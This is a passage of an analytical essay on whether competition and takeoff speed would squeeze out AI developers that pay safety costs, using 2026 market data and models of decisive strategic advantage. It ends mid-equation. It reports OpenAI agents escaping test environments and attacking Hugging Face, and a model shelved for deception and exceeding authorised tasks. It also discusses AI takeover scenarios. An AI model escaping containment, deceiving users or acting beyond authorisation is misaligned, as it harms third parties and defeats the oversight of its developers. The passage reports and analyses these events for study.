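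The concrete industry is very different from AI, and Backus compared more competitive markets with less competitive ones, so some selection could still occur in all of them. But the result fits the manufacturing data, in which most productivity growth also took place inside firms. Both suggest that competition works more by making firms adapt than by eliminating them.

If competition works mainly by making managers cut what they see as slack, slow markets may not protect safety work, because months of testing that customers don't notice are an obvious thing to cut.

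The evidence for fast adaptation is weaker than the evidence for slow elimination. Changes inside a firm include new machines, better products and improved training, most of which have nothing to do with abandoning a costly practice, and some changes make the firm worse. If firms quickly copied whatever worked for their rivals, the large productivity gaps that Fontanelli describes would close, so their persistence suggests that imitation is also slow. Cancelling a test may spread faster, since it takes no new skill, but none of these studies measured how quickly firms give up practices that are costly and easy to drop.

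Blume and Easley suggest that the balance between growth and learning depends on the speed of each. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they buy and sell, so learning drives long-run outcomes. In well-developed financial markets, trading may be much faster than learning, so shifts in wealth matter more. AI could resemble either. A programmer can send the next request to a different model immediately, but a hospital or a ministry may take a year to replace a supplier, by which time the supplier's managers will have read about several rival releases.

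### What carries over to AI

Some features of the AI market should make selection faster than in manufacturing. The leading models are closer substitutes than a Fiat and a Ferrari, since customers use them for many of the same tasks, and many customers can switch easily. A short delay can therefore lose a developer a lot of revenue. Suppose two developers both finish a new generation of equally good models every 60 days, but one of them tests each model for an extra 15 days before release. In the extreme case where every customer always uses the newest generation, the careful developer sells nothing for 15 days out of every 60 and loses a quarter of the sales it would have had without the delay.

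Those customers return just as easily when the careful developer's own model appears. The loss compounds only if the missing revenue makes the next model later or worse. In that case, each release starts from a worse position than the last, and the odds rule is more accurate. Otherwise, the developer is a quarter smaller than it would have been, which resembles the one-off effect in the manufacturing data.

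Frequent releases also give customers more chances to compare suppliers. In manufacturing, sales growth followed changes in relative productivity, and a new AI model can change developers' relative performance as soon as it is released. A developer may lose customers to a rival with a better model even if its own last three models were excellent.

High capital needs could also speed up elimination. A developer that has to raise money for its next model depends on what investors expect, and they can refuse to fund it before many customers have left. Selection would then happen in a few large steps. For example, a careful developer might look healthy for two years and then fail to raise enough for the next generation of chips. This risk gives its managers an incentive to cut safety work before they approach investors, so dependence on outside capital speeds up adaptation as well.

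Some backers, however, don't need a quick return. Friedman treated outside money as an exception that could keep an unprofitable firm alive, but it may be normal for an AI developer with a rich parent company or patient investors. Such a developer can lose money throughout a one-year takeoff without risk of closing if its backers have already committed the funds. Over a ten-year takeoff, the backers would have to renew that commitment several times, and each time they could insist on less testing.

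The manufacturing evidence also gives some reason to expect weak selection among companies of this size. Dosi and colleagues found that shifts in share between firms usually mattered relatively more among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones. This was true in 18 of 20 comparable industries in Britain and 10 of 11 in the United States, but in only a bare majority of those in France and Germany. In the study of new American firms, selection was stronger in services, low-tech industries and less concentrated industries. AI companies sell a service, but their industry is high-tech and led by a few large developers.

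For a while, growing demand may protect careful developers more than anything else. If careless developers double their sales every year and testing lowers careful developers' growth factor by 10 percent, the careful ones still grow by 80 percent a year. They can pay their staff and suppliers, and nothing forces them to close. If growth later slows so that careless developers expand by only 5 percent a year, careful ones with the same handicap shrink by 5.5 percent a year. A takeoff that ends while demand is still growing quickly would be over before careful developers started to shrink.

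However, a careful developer could stay in business and still fall behind the frontier. If the cost of training a leading model also doubles every year, a careful developer that could just afford one at the start can cover 90 percent of the cost after one year and 59 percent after five. It could keep selling older or smaller models profitably for a long time and test all of them thoroughly, while developers that did less testing built the most capable systems.

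## What competition has done so far to AI developers that accept safety costs

In ordinary industries, competition seems to remove weaker firms slowly and change the surviving ones somewhat faster. Both processes could be much faster among AI developers, which release new models every few months and in some cases multiply their revenue within a year. The number of rounds of competition that fit into a takeoff depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast customers and investors react. Data from 2025 and 2026 give rough figures for both speeds.

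### The pace of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 2.3 points while a developer holds back a finished model for two months.

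Progress has recently been faster than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of 11.5 points in five months, when the trend would have added about 6. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

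*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour must have sped up if the pace of capability progress has doubled. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The estimate depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally, but it makes a one-year transition harder to dismiss.

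OpenAI has also reported faster progress. Between March and October 2026, the share of delegated research tasks that its agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the agents' abilities may have improved by less than this.

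The most dramatic figure is for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A LessWrong commenter, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the accumulated improvements then arrived together. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls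 therefore doesn't mean that takeoff will be seven times shorter.

The acceleration also varies by type of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up on three of four measures, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Customers with other needs may notice less difference from one month's model to the next.

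If AI progress speeds up and the market doesn't, developers go through fewer rounds of competition for the same amount of progress. At the trend rate, a gain of 42 points on Epoch's index takes three years, and a customer on an annual contract would choose a supplier three times in that period. At twice that rate, the same gain takes a year and a half, and the customer would choose once or twice.

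### The pace of the market

Thirteen models set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. The average gap was 62 days up to November 2025 and 41 days after that. Some of these records would mean little to a customer. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The record passed from one company to another only five times, about once every four months. Google held it for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that autumn.

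Revenue can move just as quickly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune's account of the company's securities filing. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Because the whole market was expanding, we can't tell from these figures how much of the money would otherwise have gone to a rival.

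Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 percent. A company that kept losing share at OpenAI's rate would fall from half the market to a tenth in about three years, far faster than anything in the manufacturing data. Anthropic, the company best known for its safety commitments, gained the most share.

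Yet only 11 percent of the customers in Menlo's survey had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Most of the shift in market share therefore probably came from new spending, which can lower a developer's share even if it keeps most of its customers.

Contracts come up for renewal less often than new models come out. Customers who use a model through its programming interface usually pay by the token (a word or part of a word) and can leave at any time, but companies that buy subscriptions for their staff often commit for a year. Investors also make decisions at intervals. Anthropic announced large funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, about six months apart. The table converts these intervals into rounds of selection.

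| Kind of round | Typical interval | In one year | In three years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New record on Epoch's index | 53 days | 7 | 21 | 69 |
| Record passes to another company | 4 months | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Large funding round | 6 months | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Renewal of an annual contract | 1 year | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one start with equal business, and the careful one's business shrinks by 10 percent relative to the other's in each round. If each annual renewal is a round, the careful developer has 47 percent of their combined business after one year, 42 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. If each new record is a round, its share is 32 percent after one year, 10 percent after three and almost nothing after ten. Menlo's figures on switching suggest that most business customers are closer to the slow case. Programmers who pay by the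 token may be closer to the fast one.

### What happened when developers accepted a cost

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it tightened security and monitoring. At the trend rate, the frontier moves about half a point on Epoch's index in two weeks, which is less than Epoch can reliably measure. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under development at the time, began reaching customers at the start of September and set a new record on the index.

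OpenAI also put most of the computing power freed by the pause to other use. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted Astra to more secure research systems in August, after signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power that its reinforcement-learning teams devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. The company still lost something, because researchers had moved to projects they had previously ranked lower, but it lost much less than the drop in Astra work alone would suggest.

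OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own office and found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

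OpenAI therefore went about two months between flagship releases, close to the usual interval between records, and it could sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Skipping the October release may have lost it some customers, but it left no visible gap in capability. It's also unclear how much of any loss was a safety tax. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so a company with no interest in safety might have shelved it too.

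The Chinese developer Moonshot made its model less capable instead of delaying it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

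Six weeks at or near the top of an index is weak evidence that a developer can survive commercially, and few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers. Moonshot was also competing mainly with other open-weight developers. Epoch scored its earlier Kimi K3 at 157.3 in July, about 5 points below the best model, or more than four months of progress at the trend rate. Removing the cyberattack material probably set Moonshot back less than the factors unrelated to safety that had already put it behind the frontier.

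Anthropic has found a way to limit the burden of its safeguards to particular customers. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations with a legitimate need for the model's abilities in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic loses some sales because it rejects some applicants and other people won't apply, but ordinary programmers lose little. It also cut the price when it released the new versions.

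Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos for four months, which set it back further, by nearly 5 points at the trend rate. Its revenue still grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, though its safety work may have slowed that growth. If that work had reduced its growth factor by 10 percent every quarter, its revenue would otherwise have grown about eighteenfold, and nobody could tell this from the accounts. Anthropic and its rivals also differed in their prices, access to chips, reputations and models' coding ability, and any of these differences could hide an effect of that size.

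These cases are evidence against the idea that a few weeks' delay, or a modest loss of ability in one field, is quickly fatal to a leading developer at the current pace. They can't rule out a smaller handicap that takes a decade to matter. All three companies could also afford the cost. A developer that dropped a safety measure because it was short of money would probably not have announced it, and one that never adopted the measure would have nothing to announce.

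Carelessness has also led to legal action. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported. If lawsuits like this succeed, tighter testing could save a developer money within a few years, but a one-year transition might end before a court ruled.

### Loosening commitments before losing customers

A developer can drop a burdensome safety practice before it loses any customers. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before they develop it further or release it. Some of these changes are visible in successive versions of the frameworks.

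The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) envisaged substantially loosening its requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might also lower them in response to an ordinary competitor, if that developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

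A similar clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

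These clauses make sense for a single company, because protecting a dangerous capability achieves less when it is already available elsewhere without protection. But when several companies reason this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's last condition slows that process, because OpenAI can weaken its safeguards but must keep them stronger than the rival's. The clauses depend on rivals' safety practices, whether or not those practices win the rivals any customers.

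Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The new policy provides for a delay if the company's leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. In the policy, Anthropic warns that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company thus justified the change with reasoning very close to the selection argument.

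Anthropic's business was growing quickly when it made this change. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times its revenue two quarters earlier, and the company had just raised more money. The timing therefore fits expected losses, or concern about what less careful rivals would do with a lead, better than it fits actual losses. Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to rivals, including the difficulty of establishing whether a model had crossed a threshold. It may have made the change partly to correct promises it had found unworkable.

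Other commitments have become stricter. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 suggests that it was serious about this requirement. The number of working weeks its staff contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the attack. Because the accident was one of the causes, the effect could fade as people forget it.

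Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants governments to make the companies' voluntary frameworks mandatory, with outside enforcement, according to Kahn. He also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards. A rule that bound every developer would remove the reason for competitor clauses.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company will meet it when AI assistance plausibly doubles the rate of improvement, compared with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes that it already has. How Anthropic treats its commitment after accepting that it has met the threshold will be better evidence of its intentions than the policy's wording.

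Rivals have also copied a practice that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures in return. The disclosures probably did each company little competitive harm, but the companies adapted towards more openness, and did so in less time than an annual contract takes to come up for renewal.

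Pachocki proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits. Each would promise not to train past a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the search for shared measures but warned that loss alone has serious drawbacks as a limit. Lorica explains that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. They could also spend the wait finding better training methods. OpenAI's researchers redirected most of their restricted computing power within a week in August, so a limit on pretraining alone might slow the developers that agreed to it much less than they intended.

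## How a small handicap grows in a slow and a fast transition

The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 set them back by at most five points on Epoch's index, assuming progress at the trend rate. During a takeoff, a gap that small could close, stay the same or widen. It could widen even if no customer noticed it, because a developer with slightly worse AI has slightly worse tools for building its next AI.

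### Why a fast takeoff might leave one project alone in front

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will be alone in the lead. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind the best. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If it lasts twenty years, the two projects overlap for nearly all of it, probably with others close behind. If it lasts about a year, the leader could end up either alone or with competitors.

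A project that finishes alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the world, whether or not it uses that ability. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about such leads, disagreed over whether the United States had this advantage in 1945, when only it had atom bombs. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

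An earlier chapter, *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, explains how a leader could pull away. At first, most of the work of improving a human-level system comes from outside it, including from discoveries made elsewhere. Bostrom defines the crossover as the point at which the system itself takes over most of this work. After the crossover, any gain in capability proportionally increases the effort going into the next improvement.

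Grace noticed that followers can keep up more easily in the first phase. If most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world must be improving about as fast as the project. Until the crossover, a careful developer benefits from much the same outside progress as its rival. After it, the developer depends mainly on its own system, which is slightly worse than its rival's.

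Bostrom also describes ways a project could jump ahead suddenly. Its programmers might find the one insight whose absence had held everyone back, or it might buy vastly more computing power for a system that had run on a small machine. He imagined a system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed, absorbing the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Developers already train their models on much of the internet, so they have already made most of that particular jump.

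In a comment on Grace's post, Christiano agreed that if AI improved very quickly, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if few people had expected it. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give a project with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a sudden change in the value of resources was a more realistic danger. If AI research went overnight from a small part of the economy to most of its value, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. That would require investors to be caught unprepared, which seems less likely now that they are funding AI developers so heavily.

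### The gap when nobody copies

Suppose first that developers learn nothing from each other. The leader's capability grows exponentially at a rate g for a time T, and a safety tax cuts the careful developer's growth rate by a fraction t. Capability here means something that has meaningful ratios, such as the amount of research a developer's AI systems can do in a day. If the two start level and the leader grows G-fold:

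leader: e^(gT) = G

careful developer: e^((1 − t)gT) = G^(1 − t)

careful developer / leader = G^(−t)

If capability grows a thousandfold, a careful developer with a tax of 10 percent ends with half the leader's capability, and one with a tax of 3 percent ends with 81 percent. The 3 percent tax is close to the 18 days in 18 months that Gan's model implies.

Neither g nor T appears in the final line, so the result is the same whether the thousandfold growth takes one year or ten. The odds rule applies again, with each doubling of capability as a round. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings however long it takes, and at a 10 percent tax each doubling reduces the careful developer's relative position by 6.7 percent.

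The result is different if growth itself accelerates. After the crossover, Bostrom's equation gives exponential growth if recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, stays constant. If recalcitrance falls as capability rises, growth is *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself increases. Tom Davidson uses a simple formula for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). With T for time, Y0 for the starting size and k for a constant that sets the pace, it is:

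Y(T) = Y0 / (1 − kY0T)

Under this formula the growth rate at any moment is kY, so something twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The effect on a follower is easiest to see by turning the formula upside down:

1/Y(T) = 1/Y0 − kT

The leader's and follower's reciprocals both fall by the same amount, kT. If the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.9, their reciprocals start at 1 and 1.11. When the leader has grown tenfold, the reciprocals are 0.1 and 0.21, so the follower is at 4.7, or 47 percent of the leader's level. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, the reciprocals are 0.01 and 0.121, and the follower is at 8 percent of the leader's level.

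A developer that starts level with the leader but whose k is 10 percent lower does about as badly. The table shows the follower's capability as a percentage of the leader's.

| Leader's growth | Exponential, level start, 10% tax | Superexponential, start at 90%, no tax | Superexponential, level start, 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 79% | 47% | 53% |
| 100-fold | 63% | 8% | 9% |
| 1,000-fold | 50% | 0.9% | 1% |

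The constant k has dropped out as well, so a takeoff of this shape produces the same ratios whether it lasts one year or ten. The leader's *clock-time lead*, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, never changes. A follower that starts at 90 percent of the leader's capability stays 41 days behind in a one-year takeoff and 13 months behind in a ten-year one. The *capability lead*, the ratio between the two at one moment, grows enormously in both cases because the growth rate keeps rising.

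Acceleration can also help a careful developer. With a 20 percent head start and a 10 percent tax, the developer would grow faster than its rival under Davidson's formula and pull further ahead. Under exponential growth, the rival would overtake it after growing about sixfold.

The formula reaches infinity in a finite time, so no real quantity can follow it to the end. Davidson expects growth to stop at the limits of technology, after which followers could catch up. Before then, a leader might make its position permanent by seizing resources that nobody else can replace. Davidson's example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

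### Trade and copying between rivals

Davidson is writing about countries. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. He thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that automates both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. If AGI did greatly accelerate growth, the largest economy would grow fastest and could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output.

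Davidson's first objection to this argument is that countries trade, so it applies to trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained access to AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

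Because countries specialise, they would lose output if they stopped trading. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half if everyone's output fell by the same proportion. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output were doubling every few weeks, the lost production might not matter for long.

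Davidson takes *diffusion* more seriously, meaning the spread of a leader's methods to others through publication, trade, copying, staff moves or theft. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, helped rivals reproduce it, because it included a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computation before answering.

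Commercial incentives would spread technology further. An American company with very capable AI would earn most by combining it with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. Its AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, their German partners could keep much of the profit. Stopping such sales would lower America's income, even if it raised America's eventual share of world output.

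Members of a bloc might also hesitate because some of them could later be outgrown themselves. If 51 of 100 equal economies combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later combine to outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't think this would necessarily deter them, since a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

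Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, but it would have to hold a monopoly on frontier AI long enough to acquire most of the world's physical capital. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would need to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that shortly after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. He later added that he should have started counting after a burst of software progress had produced much stronger AI, which makes monthly doubling more plausible.

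Two developers in the same country depend more on a shared economy for their growth than two countries do. They buy chips from the same suppliers and recruit from the same pool of researchers, and the careful one may be able to rent its rival's models. The compounding in the table therefore applies only to the advantages that each developer keeps to itself.

### A lead in months and a lead in ideas

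A fast takeoff may not be necessary for a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world.

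He began with history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. The Gulf War of 1991 provides some support. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the American-led coalition had a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology and crushed the world's fourth-largest army without outnumbering it.

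Kokotajlo then argued that a project could keep such a lead. Leaks and spying would not speed up by a factor of 10 to 100, he argued, because people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought investors' demands for profit would not speed up that much either. DeepMind had gone years without a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought one company could keep secrets better than an entire economy.

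In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused leads measured in clock time with leads measured in secret ideas. If a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and each project finds 100 a year, the lead is three years. If both start finding 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

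He compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the highway. Davidson's formula likewise gives a constant lag of 41 days. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, representing discoveries that everyone can use, the distance between them grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

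Public discoveries also reduce the effect of a safety tax. If nine-tenths of a developer's progress comes from them, a 10 percent cut in its own research slows its total progress by only about 1 percent. By the exponential formula, it would end a thousandfold takeoff with 93 percent of the leader's capability, instead of the 50 percent it would have if all its progress came from its own research.

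A reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, the correction doesn't make domination harder in a faster takeoff. When progress speeds up tenfold, a project's clock-time lead falls tenfold, but so does the clock-time lead it needs. Speed alone would not create or remove the advantage, which matches the exponential formula.

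Kokotajlo still held two of his disputed claims, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff and that leads of that length are reasonably common today. He also thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be doing enough to win. But he now thought that, to the extent that many projects share in the progress, a strong automatic force works against any one of them winning.

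Christiano had raised a different objection to the 2019 argument. He argued that a project that hoards its discoveries gives up the income from selling them, so it can buy less computing power and less access to other companies' technology. If its ideas were good enough to take over the world, it could do so faster by selling products. Kokotajlo replied that investors and governments could support a secretive project for several years. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that a company could profit from its ideas without revealing them, as Google does when it sells access to its search engine. Most leading developers sell their models this way too, although rivals can learn something by training on the models' answers.

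Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically until it could easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo did not think this ruled out companies gaining control, because he imagined a corporation taking over a government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

Kokotajlo argued that Davidson's 2025 essay overestimated diffusion. Engineers who take apart a rival's new product work at human speed, he said, so if the leader were advancing 100 times faster than normal, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. Spying would also become less useful once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be largely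 true if the followers' AI were as good as the leader's, but he expected it to be much worse.

### When a lead feeds itself

The speed of diffusion is central to a model by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, who asks when an early lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, through gaps in technology, in the use of AI across the economy and in computing hardware. The equation for technology is:

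change in technology gap = φ + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. The term φ is a temporary head start, and β measures how much a bloc learns by using AI widely. The most important number is λ. If λ is negative, copying outweighs any self-reinforcement and the gap tends to close. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, so the gap tends to grow faster as it widens.

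A lead can grow even if λ is negative. Wider use of AI generates data that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. The lead grows if the product of these two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. If those rates were 14 and 20 percent a year, two feedback effects of 0.17 each would be just enough. A leader can also spend its higher income on chips, which allow more use, more learning and more income.

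Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that between 40 and 60 percent of the simulations reached a hundredfold income gap that was still widening, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. Self-reinforcing technology contributed to 96 percent of these cases. Those cases took a median of about 10 years to reach the gap, though some took only three. Feedback from use and investment alone produced the gap in 82 cases, with a median of about 14.5 years.

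The 40 to 60 percent figure does not estimate how likely dominance is. Sytsma let λ range from −0.30 to 0.50. If the simulations sampled that range evenly, λ would be positive in five out of eight of them, and most of the result would follow from the choice of range. The model also keeps each coefficient constant within a simulation. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but stay finite instead of growing endlessly.

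In the simulations, early action by the follower worked much better than late action. One policy slowed the leader's research and restricted its expansion. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, this policy still prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90 percent of the cases driven by use and investment, but in only 12 percent of those driven by self-reinforcing technology. If AI developers resemble these blocs, a careful developer that waits until its disadvantage is obvious may act too late.

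### Speed with both copying and customers

A simplified version of Sytsma's equation can show how speed affects capability and market share at the same time. The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Let z be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the careful developer's, so z is zero when they are level. It changes at the rate:

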